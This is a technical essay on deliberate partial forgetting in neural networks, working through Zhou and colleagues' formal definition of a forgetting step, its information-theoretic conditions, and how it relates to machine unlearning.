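# Partial forgetting in neural networks: lower accuracy with some information kept, and how it relates to machine unlearning

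## Training, information and two meanings of forgetting

Partial forgetting in a neural network is the loss of some, but not all, of the network's information about its training data. Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, proposed inducing it on purpose. Their forgetting step lowers a trained network's accuracy on its training data but leaves some information about those data in place. They argued that repeating this step several times, with more training after each, can make the network better at its task. Machine unlearning is a separate field that aims to remove the influence of chosen training data, such as photographs of someone who has withdrawn consent, from a finished model. Comparing the two requires some concepts from machine learning and information theory.

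### Training a classifier

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph of a flower to one of 102 species. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. The first layer receives the pixels, and the last produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

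Before training, the weights have random values (the network is "randomly initialised"). The training data are pairs of an input and its correct label. The training program runs a small batch of inputs through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores get further from the labels. It then calculates how the loss would change with each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and moves on to the next batch. Zhou and colleagues used batches of 32 and 200 passes through the data, which for their flower dataset of 1,020 training images meant about 6,400 small adjustments of every weight. Whatever the trained network retains of any one image is spread across the weights and mixed with traces of all the others, so removing that image's influence is harder than deleting a file.

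Training accuracy is the share of training examples that a network classifies correctly. Chance accuracy is the average accuracy of many randomly initialised networks on the same data. It is about 1/K for K balanced classes, or a little under 1% for the flowers. A single untrained network may score somewhat above or below this average.

High training accuracy does not guarantee good answers on new inputs. On the flower data, Zhou and colleagues' network came to fit nearly all of its training images, but after one ordinary run of training it classified only about 51% of the test images correctly. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish training, which reduces error on a finite dataset, from learning, which reduces expected error on the whole distribution behind it. Part of the gap comes from memorisation. A network with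 enough weights can fit a training picture of a cat labelled "chair", but it would not have learned to give that label from the other pictures. Triantafillou and colleagues use a standard score for memorisation from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman. It is the probability that a network trained with the example gives its label, minus the probability that a network trained without it does. The score is large for the mislabelled cat and close to zero for a typical picture of a cat with the right label.

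### Measuring information

Accuracy measures how often a network answers correctly. A separate quantity, mutual information, is the usual measure of how much the weights reveal about the training data.

It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a random quantity. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). The unit is the bit if the logarithm is base 2, and the nat, about 1.44 bits, if it is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to guess.

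The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a fair coin toss reported by a faulty instrument that shows the wrong face 10% of the time. The uncertainty about the toss is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, because the instrument may have erred. The report therefore carries about 0.53 bits about the toss. It would carry 0.19 bits if the instrument erred 25% of the time, and none if it erred 50% of the time. At a 90% error rate it would again carry 0.53 bits, because anyone who knows the error rate can reverse the reports.

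Mutual information can also be written using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it generally changes if P and Q swap places. Mutual information is the divergence of the actual joint distribution of X and Y from the joint distribution they would have if independent. For the coin, the toss and report are both heads with probability 0.45 and both tails with probability 0.45, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.05. Under independence, all four outcomes would have probability 0.25. The sum is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), which is again 0.53 bits. Because KL divergence is zero only for identical distributions, mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. In machine unlearning, KL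 divergence is also used to measure how far an altered model is from the model it should resemble.

If a second, equally faulty instrument reads the first one's report instead of the coin, its output is wrong when exactly one of the two errs. This happens 18% of the time, so the output carries only 0.32 bits about the toss. By the data-processing inequality, no such chain can gain information: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). This holds because Z adds nothing about X once Y is known, so Y and Z together carry exactly as much information about X as Y does alone. Together they must also carry at least as much as Z alone, so Z cannot carry more than Y.

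Let D be the training dataset, W the trained weights and W′ the weights after an alteration that uses only W and fresh random numbers. Then I(W′;D) ≤ I(W;D). (This is only meaningful if D is drawn at random from possible datasets, because a fixed dataset has zero entropy.) Overwriting a few layers with new random values is one such alteration, so it cannot add information about the data, however the network behaves afterwards. But an alteration need not remove information either, and one that can be undone exactly, such as swapping two weights, removes none. The inequality is no longer guaranteed if the procedure uses the data again, as in further training or any method that uses the training examples to decide which weights to overwrite.

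### Weakening a network and deleting data

Machine-learning researchers have mostly treated forgetting as a defect. The best-known case is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses much of its performance on an old task when it trains on a new one. Zhou and colleagues adapted their title from Robert French's 1999 article on that subject, but they took their view of forgetting from psychology. People remember material longer when they space out their study sessions, and in 1970 Robert Bjork and Ted Allen traced the benefit to the material becoming less accessible between sessions. The counterpart in a network is to disturb some of the weights, retrain on the same task, and repeat. This procedure does not target any particular training example. Zhou and colleagues hypothesise that a well-chosen disturbance destroys mainly brittle or memorised detail, and that retraining then strengthens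 the features that survive and keep proving useful.

Machine unlearning starts by dividing the training data into a forget set, which contains the examples whose influence is to be removed, and a retain set, which contains all the others. The usual standard of success is the retrained model, produced by running the same training procedure from scratch on the retain set only. *Erase at the Core* (2026), a paper on unlearning in image classifiers, treats this model as the gold-standard reference and distinguishes requests to remove individual examples from requests to remove whole classes. The type of request affects what the retrained model can do. If the forget set were a dozen flower pictures by one photographer, the retrained model would probably still name many of those flowers correctly, because it would have been trained on other pictures of the same species. But if the forget set were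 every picture of one species, the model would have had no example from which to learn that species' name.

Retraining is also the obvious way to carry out a deletion, but it takes a lot of computation for large models. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) add in their survey *Machine Unlearning* that it may be impossible when the training data are inaccessible, as in federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stay with their owners. Most research on unlearning therefore focuses on ways to alter the original model that take less computation than retraining.

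Privacy was the first motive for machine unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws elsewhere give people a right to have their data erased. Erasing a database record is not enough, because a membership inference attack can reveal from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Safety became a motive later, as researchers tried to rid language models of knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. A model's owner may also want to undo the effect of mislabelled examples or of data that an attacker planted.

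### Mixed usage

These two lines of work share some of their vocabulary. *Learn, Unlearn and Relearn* (Ramkumar, Arani and Zonooz, 2023), a paper on training with data that arrive in large batches, uses "unlearning" to mean re-randomising a subset of a network's weights before the next batch. Its method, LURE, deletes no specified data. It belongs with the work of Zhou and colleagues, which the paper cites as a predecessor and uses as a baseline. "Selective forgetting" is also ambiguous. The Ramkumar and Zhou papers both use it for the loss of undesirable information in general, while Xu and colleagues list "selectively forgetting" as another name for machine unlearning.

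Even among researchers who do start from a forget set, the word has spread. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on terminology in research on large language models, found it attached to at least five other things:

- making certain outputs less likely
- scrambling the internal activations that certain prompts produce
- overwriting facts with different ones
- training a model to refuse
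- filtering a system's inputs or outputs without touching the weights

They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified forget set, judged against the retrained model. In their example, it is unclear whether a request to "forget Stephen King" covers his biography, his novels, quotations or discussion of the film adaptations. Someone has to make that policy decision, and a model that then does not discuss the novels may still be fully influenced by the text it was trained on.

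Triantafillou and colleagues see the same confusion but propose nearly the opposite remedy. They would call removing the influence of specific examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. They illustrate this with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. After unlearning, it fails on both circles and stars. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore use "untraining" for what Yoon and colleagues call the only true unlearning. Yoon and colleagues' definition is more useful for a comparison with forgetting steps, because it specifies both the data to be removed and the reference model, whereas Triantafillou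 and colleagues concede that in practice it may be impossible to list every instance of a behaviour in a dataset.

Two surveys of forgetting use broader categories, based on whether the forgetting is wanted. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides forgetting into harmful and beneficial, and lists both the reduction of overfitting and machine unlearning as beneficial. *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* (Sha, Nunes and Haller, 2024) distinguishes selective from detrimental forgetting, and places both better generalisation (citing Zhou and colleagues) and compliance with privacy law under selective forgetting. This is a reasonable way to organise a literature, but it is weak evidence that forgetting to improve generalisation and machine unlearning share a mechanism or a standard of success.

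Zhou and colleagues do not connect their definition of forgetting to machine unlearning. Their appendix on other types of forgetting discusses catastrophic forgetting at some length but does not mention data deletion. It also covers the information bottleneck, the idea that ordinary training gradually reduces the information that a network's layers carry about the input. Any connection to unlearning therefore has to be argued for, and a remark by Xu and colleagues is a starting point. They deny that catastrophic forgetting amounts to unlearning, because a network can lose accuracy while anyone who analyses its weights can still recover information about the data. Zhou and colleagues similarly require a forgetting step to lower accuracy while leaving some information.

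Whether a drop in accuracy with some information kept is a success or a failure depends largely on what the information is about. Zhou and colleagues' condition concerns the training data as a whole, and a model that has unlearned perfectly would normally satisfy it too, since it should still hold plenty of information about the retain set. An unlearning method is judged worse for leaving residual information, which is information about the forget set beyond what a retrained model would hold.

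## The definition of a forgetting step

Zhou and colleagues loosely describe a forgetting step as any process that lowers training accuracy, then define it formally with one condition on accuracy and one on mutual information. Read literally, these conditions exclude most ordinary random resets of a network's weights and allow some operations that remove no information. Both problems have fairly simple fixes, but the fixes differ in which operations they allow.

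### The two conditions

The definition uses the following quantities:

- D is the training dataset, which contains n examples.
- N is a network trained on D, and Acc(N) is its training accuracy.
- C is chance accuracy on D.
- U is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
- f is the operation itself. It takes N and U and returns another network with the same architecture.

U supplies whatever randomness f needs. One number is enough, because its endless binary digits amount to an unlimited supply of independent coin flips. The operation f is a forgetting step if it meets two conditions:

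(i) P( Acc(f(N,U)) < Acc(N) | Acc(N) > C ) = 1

(ii) I( f(N,U); D ) > 0

Condition (i) means that whenever the network starts above chance accuracy, the step lowers its training accuracy with probability 1. Zhou and colleagues require this drop because it allows for relearning. The restriction to networks above chance makes sense because an untrained network has no learned accuracy to lose, and a random reset would raise its accuracy about as often as lower it. The drop can be any size, so one additional error on the 1,020 flower images is enough.

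Condition (ii) requires the altered network to keep some information about the training data. Zhou and colleagues include it so that forgetting removes only part of that information. Without it, replacing the trained network with a freshly initialised one could count as forgetting, and forget-and-relearn would reduce to repeatedly training from scratch.

The mutual information between millions of weights and a dataset is hard to measure, so Zhou and colleagues add a practical test. For "standard neural networks", they write, it is sufficient to show that training accuracy after the step is lower than before but higher than chance, a range called the accuracy band. They apply this reasoning to iterative magnitude pruning, which deletes a network's smallest weights and returns the others to their initial values. Earlier work had found that the resulting network scores above chance before any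 retraining, so they conclude that it retains information from the previous round.

An operation can meet both conditions and still leave accuracy outside the band, because the band is not part of the definition. For example, swapping the two outputs of a classifier with balanced classes and 100% training accuracy lowers its accuracy to 0%, well below the band. The swap counts as a forgetting step even though it removes no information, since swapping the outputs back undoes it. This example does not settle whether a score inside the band proves that information remains. The test is weaker than condition (i) in one respect, because a drop in one run does not show that every draw of U would produce one.

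### A lookup table with four labels

To illustrate the conditions, suppose the "network" is a lookup table for four fixed inputs. A separate fair coin toss decides each input's label, and training copies the four labels into the table. The trained table has an accuracy of 1 and carries 4 bits of information about the dataset, because it removes all uncertainty about the four tosses. A randomly filled table is right half the time on average, so C is 0.5.

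Now let f replace the last two entries with new coin flips. The first two entries still reveal their labels, and the new ones are independent of the data, so the information falls from 4 bits to 2. The accuracy depends on how the new flips land:

| New entries that match the old labels | Probability | Accuracy after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 1 |
| One | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0.5 |

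The expected accuracy is 0.75, but in a quarter of cases the flips reproduce the old entries and accuracy does not fall. The probability in condition (i) is therefore 3/4 instead of 1, so the operation does not meet the definition of a forgetting step as written. This is awkward, because deleting exactly half of the information is about as clear a case of partial removal as one could construct.

The same problem affects real networks. Suppose a network gives one class a strictly higher score than the others on every training example. The scores vary continuously with the weights, so there is a small region around the old weights where no training prediction changes and training accuracy stays the same. If the reset draws new weights from a distribution that covers this region, such as a normal distribution, they have a tiny but positive probability of landing in it. For example, if each of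 a million reset weights independently had a one-in-ten chance of landing close enough to its old value, the chance that all of them did would be 1 in 10^1,000,000.

This estimate is too low because it counts only draws close to the old weights. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) study a procedure called guess and check, which draws random networks until one classifies the whole training set correctly. They assume that a smaller "teacher" network produced the labels, and they bound the probability that a random network computes the same function as the teacher. In their simplest case, the networks have one hidden layer and no biases, and each weight of the random network is equally likely to take any of Q values, one of which is zero. A random network then matches the teacher with probability at least Q^−(d₀d* + d), where d₀ is the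 number of inputs, d* the number of hidden neurons in the teacher and d the number in the random network. With 10 inputs, 2 hidden neurons in the teacher and 100 in the random network, only 120 of the random network's 1,100 weights have to take particular values, because the 98 surplus neurons have no effect if their outgoing weights are zero, whatever their incoming weights are. The probability is still far too small to matter in an experiment, but it is greater than zero, so condition (i) does not hold.

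Condition (i) can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to chance. Knowledge evolution, a method published by Ahmed Taha and colleagues in 2021, reinitialises the same fixed subset of weights at the start of every round of training. When Zhou and colleagues ran it on the flower data, the reset stopped causing any forgetting after the first two rounds, and training accuracy stayed near 100%. They therefore expected no benefit from the retraining. The same reset can thus be a forgetting step early in the procedure and stop being one a few rounds later.

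One way to repair condition (i) is to require that accuracy drop with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. Random resets that nearly always lower accuracy then qualify. The table with two new entries would qualify only if δ were at least 1/4, but a table with 20 new entries would avoid a drop only about once in a million times. This version keeps the purpose of the condition, because almost every step leaves something to relearn. Its drawbacks are that someone has to choose δ, and that over T steps the chance of at least one step without a drop could be as high as Tδ.

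Another repair is to require a drop in expected accuracy, averaged over U. The table then qualifies, since its expected accuracy falls from 1 to 0.75, and nobody has to choose a threshold. But this version is too permissive, because it also admits an operation that leaves the table alone 99 times out of 100 and refills it with coin flips the other time. That operation lowers expected accuracy from 1 to 0.995 and preserves plenty of information on average, yet it usually does nothing. Requiring a drop with high probability is closer to what Zhou and colleagues intended.

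Another option is to keep the condition and change the operation, redrawing the two entries until at least one differs from before. Accuracy then always falls. However, the new entries now depend on the data, because anyone who sees them can rule out one of the four possible pairs of labels. This gives them 2 − log₂3, or about 0.42 bits, of information, so the table carries 2.42 bits instead of 2. For a network that still makes some training errors, checking whether accuracy fell would also require the training data, which f does not receive.

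### The dataset as a random quantity

Zhou and colleagues write D as a fixed list of examples and do not specify a distribution it comes from. A fixed list has zero entropy, so condition (ii) only makes sense if D is one of many datasets that could have occurred.

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, describe how to calculate the mutual information between a network's weights and its training dataset. Training on each possible dataset yields a distribution over weights. The mutual information is the average KL divergence of these distributions from the distribution of weights across all possible datasets. Calculating it requires averaging over every dataset that might have occurred, which is generally unrealistic. They estimate it only for a toy problem, in which a model learns the mean of 100 numbers.

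The answer also depends on the assumed distribution. If the coins that determined the four labels landed heads nine times in ten, each label would have an entropy of 0.47 bits. The trained table would then carry 1.9 bits about the data instead of 4, and replacing two entries would leave 0.9 bits.

The definition also requires choosing which part of the data to treat as random. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), a paper on removing chosen data from image classifiers, treats the forget set as random and the retain set as fixed and known. If the first two labels in the lookup table are likewise known in advance and only the last two are random, the table carries 2 bits before the step and none after it. The same step therefore fails condition (ii), which it satisfied by 2 bits when all the labels were random.

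### Functions and weights

In the formal definition, f takes a function and returns a function, both from the set that the architecture can compute. The resets used in practice overwrite weights instead. The difference matters because different settings of the weights can compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many ways to change a network's weights without changing its output on any input. For example, two hidden neurons can be swapped together with all their connections. If a neuron uses the ReLU activation, which passes positive values through and turns negative values into zero, its incoming weights can also be multiplied by a positive constant and its outgoing weights divided by the same constant.

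Because of this, the same reset can have different effects on two networks that compute the same function. For a positive input x, a ReLU neuron with one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 3 contributes 6x to the output, and so does a neuron with weights of 20 and 0.3. If a reset keeps the incoming weight and redraws the outgoing one as 0.5, the first neuron contributes x and the second contributes 10x. The function alone does not determine the result, so the reset is not an operation on functions.

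The obvious fix is to let f act on the weights. Condition (i) stays the same, because accuracy depends only on the function the weights compute. Condition (ii) becomes easier to meet, because the weights can contain information that the function does not.

Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, make this distinction to bound the gap between training and test error. They point out that a network's weights may contain information about the training data that its predictions never use. By the data-processing inequality, predictions on a given set of inputs cannot carry more information about the training data than the weights do. They also note that a whole prediction function is hard to treat as a random quantity when the possible inputs are unlimited, so they fix n pairs of examples and flip a coin for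 each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. They measure how much the network's predictions on these examples reveal about the coin flips. If training involves no randomness, each outcome of the flips will usually produce different weights, so the weights often reveal all n bits, while the predictions may reveal far fewer.

An extreme case shows why the choice matters for forgetting. Suppose someone trains a network and then sets every weight in its last layer to zero, so that it gives the same answer for every input. Its function now carries no information about the data, so condition (ii) fails if it refers to functions. But the earlier layers are unchanged and may still hold most of what the network learned, and retraining would start from them. The information in the weights is therefore more relevant to forget-and-relearn. The lookup table does not show this difference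 because its entries are its function.

Achille and colleagues propose another measure that works for a single dataset, so it does not need a distribution over datasets. It depends on how precisely one has to specify the weights to keep the training loss low. Weights that one could randomise without affecting the loss count as holding no information. However, the measure would give the wrong answer for the constant function. With the last layer at zero, changing the earlier layers does not affect the loss, so the measure would assign them no information even though retraining could make them useful again.

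### How much information, and which

Condition (ii) sets no minimum above zero. Replacing three of the four table entries leaves 1 bit about the dataset, which satisfies it. Refilling the whole table with coin flips, and redrawing until the number of heads has the same parity (odd or even) as before, also leaves 1 bit and satisfies it. But that bit gives no information about any single label, and the table's expected accuracy is 0.5, the same as for a table filled at random.

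The condition also sets no maximum on I(f(N,U); D), so swapping the outputs of a two-class classifier can pass. The definition would match the idea of partial removal if it also required I(f(N,U); D) to be smaller than I(N; D). The swap would then fail, while the table with two new entries would still pass.

Even this version would treat all information alike. Suppose that two of the four labels in the table are mistakes. Replacing the two wrong entries leaves 2 bits, as does replacing the two right ones, but only the first removes the mistakes. Zhou and colleagues address this in their hypothesis about relearning, which predicts better results when the step preserves desirable features. They also expect the amount of forgetting to matter, and write of a "Goldilocks zone of forgetting". A network that forgets too little may return to much the same solution, while one that forgets too much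 cannot build on earlier rounds. They leave the location of this zone to future work. The definition therefore identifies steps that could be useful, but doesn't indicate which ones will help.

### Catastrophic forgetting and forgetting events

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old task through learning a new one. Zhou and colleagues call the problem of preventing it "in some sense the opposite" of theirs, because they assume that the original task remains available for relearning. Their two conditions still allow the operation f to be training on a second task, and they suggest that a well-chosen second task might even be a useful forgetting step.

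Catastrophic forgetting can lower a model's accuracy without erasing the underlying information. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that many drops in performance occur because early training on a new task disrupts how a model applies its knowledge to the old one. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies and then on new biographies whose answers resembled those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, then partly recovered although none of its biographies had reappeared in training, and later declined slowly. The recovery must have come from information that survived the collapse.

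Palit and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a much smaller model and traced the collapse to a shift of all the old facts' internal representations in the same direction. The shift favoured the new answers but barely changed the positions of the old facts relative to one another. Even when accuracy was lowest, the correct answer for most old facts still ranked first among the answers in the old facts' half of the vocabulary. As with the swapped outputs, accuracy fell sharply while most of the information stayed in place. The later decline instead came from a build-up of changes specific to each fact.

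In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) define a forgetting event as a network misclassifying a single training example that it classified correctly one update earlier. These events happen during ordinary training, with no reset and no second task. Toneva and colleagues repeated training five times on each of several datasets and counted the examples that the network learned and never forgot in any run. These examples made up 91.7% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 31.3% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When the researchers randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network forgot every mislabelled example at least once.

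The drop in accuracy after a forgetting step equals the number of examples that go from right to wrong, minus the number that go from wrong to right, all divided by n. A step that meets condition (i) must therefore turn at least one right answer wrong. But a step can do this without meeting condition (i). For example, a reset that makes 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right leaves accuracy unchanged.

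In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) object to measuring forgetting by average accuracy, since recalling one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They count changes question by question, before and after a stage of further training, and subtract the changes that guessing would produce. This correction can be large, since two models that guess independently on two-option questions would show 25% "forgetting" even if neither knew any of the answers. Harmon and colleagues add that even the corrected figure may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge that the model still has.

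Other researchers define forgetting by whether an attacker can detect the example. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such definition, by Matthew Jagielski and colleagues. A training procedure has forgotten an example if a privacy attack on that example succeeds at no more than a chosen rate, a given number of steps after the procedure last used it. This definition is closer to the concerns of machine unlearning than condition (i). Wei and colleagues warn that poor accuracy on memorised examples does not mean that the network has lost all their features, because these examples remain easier to detect than typical ones.

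*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that does not use accuracy, because a model can lose relevant knowledge without any immediate change in performance. Under this definition, a model has forgotten something if training on data sampled from its own predictions changes those predictions on average, since such data contain nothing new to it. An exact Bayesian learner does not forget in this sense. Suppose a learner starts with every bias of a coin equally likely, then sees 7 heads and 3 tails. It gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Training on a simulated toss moves this to 9/13 if the toss lands heads and 8/13 if it lands tails, and the weighted average is still 2/3.

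Neural networks trained in the usual way failed the test in every setting that Sanati and colleagues tried. Training was most efficient at an intermediate level of forgetting, which resembles the Goldilocks zone. But Sanati and colleagues studied the small amounts of forgetting that accompany ordinary weight updates, and they measured how quickly the training loss falls. Zhou and colleagues study deliberate resets and accuracy on new images.

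## What accuracy reveals about the information that remains

Zhou and colleagues treat accuracy inside the band as sufficient evidence that an altered network still carries information about its training data. The inference rests on two premises that they do not spell out:

1. The step brings in no knowledge about the task from outside the training data.
2. A network that is independent of the training data scores only at chance, on average.

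Both premises hold for a network that starts from random weights and trains on a single dataset, but they can fail in other ordinary settings, such as when a network starts from pretrained weights. Even when they hold, accuracy at or below chance does not show that the information is gone.

### From accuracy to information

If the n training examples are independent draws from one source and the altered network is independent of them, the network's expected accuracy on them equals its expected accuracy on new examples from that source. In *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, Xu and Raginsky (2017) compare the actual dataset and network with an imaginary pair in which the same kind of network is independent of the dataset. They show that the two pairs can differ in expected error only if the mutual information between the actual dataset and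 network is positive.

A difference between expected training accuracy and expected accuracy on new data therefore proves that some information remains. Accuracy above chance alone does not prove this, because a network could do equally well on the training data and on new data without having used the training data. Under the second premise, a network independent of the training data would have chance accuracy on average, so an average above chance rules out independence. The first premise is the usual reason to believe the second, since a network with no knowledge from the training data or elsewhere should do no better than an untrained one.

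Iterative magnitude pruning meets both premises, because its initial weights are random and the choice of which ones to delete comes only from training on the dataset. RIFLE, another method that Zhou and colleagues count as forget-and-relearn, is a less clear case. It starts from a pretrained network, whose weights already contain outside knowledge, and periodically reinitialises the final layer while training on a new task. If a forgetting step returned a pretrained language model to its state before training on a new task, the model might still answer many of that task's questions correctly, although it would hold no information about the task's data.

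A single untrained network can also beat chance accuracy by luck. If the labels are random, the effect of luck shrinks as the number of examples grows. On 1,000 random labels from ten classes, the accuracy of an untrained network has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, so a score of 15% would be more than five standard deviations above chance. When the labels follow a visible pattern, however, adding examples does not remove the effect of luck. Suppose the task is to tell daytime photographs from nighttime ones. An untrained network whose output happens to rise with brightness might classify 90% of them correctly, and one whose output falls with brightness might classify only 10% correctly. Average accuracy across many untrained networks is still 50%, so the test needs to average over repeated resets, each with new random numbers.

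### Four hard cases

Accuracy and information come apart in both directions:

| Operation | Training accuracy afterwards | Information about the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a network trained on other data from the same source | Inside the band | None |
| Invert every answer of a perfect two-class classifier | 0% | All of it |
| Reset only the last layer | Chance, on average | Everything in the earlier layers |
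| Reset every layer | Chance, on average | None |

The first case is a counterexample to the sufficiency claim. The flower network classified about 51% of its test images correctly after one ordinary run of training. A network trained on a different set of 1,020 flower images should therefore classify about 51% of the original training images correctly, because they would be new to it. This is far above chance (under 1%) and well below the original network's accuracy of nearly 100%. But if the two sets of images are independent draws, the new network carries no information about the original set. The formal definition allows an operation to ignore the network it receives and return stored weights, such as the new network's. Only condition (ii) excludes this operation, and the band test would wrongly accept it. For the same reason, good accuracy on a forget set does not show that an unlearned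 model still holds information about that set.

Inverting a two-class classifier's answers swaps its outputs and removes no information. Inverting them only for images whose top-left pixel is darker than the median reduces accuracy to about 50%, which is chance, but repeating the operation restores all the original answers.

Resetting the last layer is the most important case in practice. The new weights for each class come from the same distribution, so every class is equally likely to get the highest score on a given image, whatever the earlier layers compute. With K classes, the expected accuracy is therefore exactly 1/K. This applies to any reset that includes the last layer, including later-layer forgetting (LLF), the method that Zhou and colleagues propose for image classifiers. LLF reinitialises every layer from a chosen depth onward and keeps the earlier ones. In one of their experiments,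 it resets only the output layer. After an LLF reset, the average accuracy is at the lower edge of the band rather than inside it, so they cannot certify LLF with their own practical test. LLF still satisfies condition (ii), because the earlier layers depend on the data they were trained on.

Resetting every layer of a network gives the same expected accuracy as resetting only the last layer, but it also erases the information held in the earlier layers. To tell the two apart, one has to examine the earlier layers or train a new last layer on top of them, and compare the result with that from an untrained network.

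### How much information memorised labels require

For random labels, accuracy also gives a minimum amount of information. Suppose that n examples have labels drawn independently and uniformly from K classes, with no relation to the inputs. Before anyone sees the network, the labels have n log K of uncertainty. Now give someone the inputs and a network with expected accuracy a. To recover the labels, this person needs to learn which of the network's answers are right. That takes at most h(a) per example on average, where h(a) = −a log a − (1−a) log(1−a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. For each wrong answer, the person also needs to learn which of the other K − 1 classes is correct, which takes at most log(K − 1). The network must supply the rest:

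I ≥ n[log K − h(a) − (1−a) log(K−1)]

This is a form of Fano's inequality. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, prove a more general version, which reduces to this formula for uniform random labels. With 1,000 examples and ten classes, it gives the following minimums:

| Training accuracy | Minimum information in bits |
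|---|---|
| 100% | 3,322 |
| 90% | 2,536 |
| 50% | 737 |
| 20% | 64 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 0% | 152 |

The minimum information that remains falls much faster than accuracy. A drop in accuracy from 100% to 90% removes almost a quarter of it, because a reader cannot tell which answers are wrong. The minimum rises again when accuracy falls below chance, since an answer that is certain to be wrong rules out one class. With two classes, this makes the formula symmetric, so 0% accuracy guarantees a full bit per label, just as 100% does.

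These figures are minimums. If an operation changes each of a perfect network's predictions to the next of the ten classes in a fixed order, accuracy falls to 0%. The formula then gives a minimum of 152 bits, but all 3,322 bits remain.

The formula does not apply to labels that are related to the inputs. The general version replaces log K with the uncertainty about a label that remains for someone who sees the input and knows how the source produces labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues illustrate this with the handwritten digits of MNIST, after changing each label with probability 0.8 to a random wrong one. A network that recognises digits perfectly would match 20% of these labels without any information about the individual changes, but the formula for uniform labels would wrongly imply that it had memorised at least 64 bits per 1,000 examples. Only accuracy above 20% requires memorisation,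 and a network that retains one bit of label noise per example must still make at least 40.5% errors. For clean photographs that an expert could label with certainty, the remaining uncertainty is zero, so even perfect accuracy does not guarantee that the network has memorised any label information.

Xu and Raginsky's result still works for such labels because it uses the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new data. For classification errors, it implies that I ≥ 2n × gap², in nats. If the flower network fits all 1,020 training images and 51% of new ones, the gap is 0.49 and the weights must contain at least 490 nats, or about 707 bits. Suppose a reset then lowers training accuracy to 60% and accuracy on new images to 45%. The gap of 0.15 would still imply at least 66 bits. For the network trained on other flower images, the expected gap is zero, so the lower bound is correctly zero.

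Comparing training accuracy with accuracy on new images is therefore a sounder test than comparing training accuracy with chance. However, it requires images that the network has not trained on, and it can miss information that remains after a forgetting step that leaves no gap, such as a last-layer reset. It also gives a weaker guarantee where both bounds apply. For 1,000 random labels from ten classes, an accuracy of 50% guarantees 462 bits of retained information by the gap bound and 737 by Fano's inequality.

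### Information in one set of weights

These bounds give a minimum but no maximum, and under idealised assumptions the information may be infinite. Suppose the data are continuous, like exact measurements, and training is deterministic, so the same dataset always produces the same weights. We can divide the possible values of one weight into m ranges that are equally likely across datasets. The dataset determines which range the weight falls into, so the two share at least log m of information. Since m can be arbitrarily large, the mutual information is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves this for the inputs and outputs of a network, and the same reasoning covers datasets and weights. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) points out that even the mean of normally distributed numbers has unbounded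 mutual information with them.

This undermines any added requirement that a forgetting step leave less information than before. If a reset leaves even one such weight unchanged, the information can be infinite both before and after. Computers store each weight in a limited number of bits, typically 16 or 32, so the amount of information is finite in practice. But if training is deterministic, that amount equals the whole entropy of the weights, including digits too small to affect any prediction.

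Steinke and Zakynthinou avoid the problem by grouping examples in pairs and treating only which member of each pair the network trained on as unknown. They measure how much the network reveals about this. The 2021 paper on black-box learning algorithms later applied their pairing method to predictions. The measure cannot exceed one bit per training example, and a network that reveals k of its training examples and nothing about the others scores k bits. By this measure, the flower network must hold at least 177 of a possible 1,020 bits. The measure is close to membership inference because it concerns recognising training examples, not reconstructing them.

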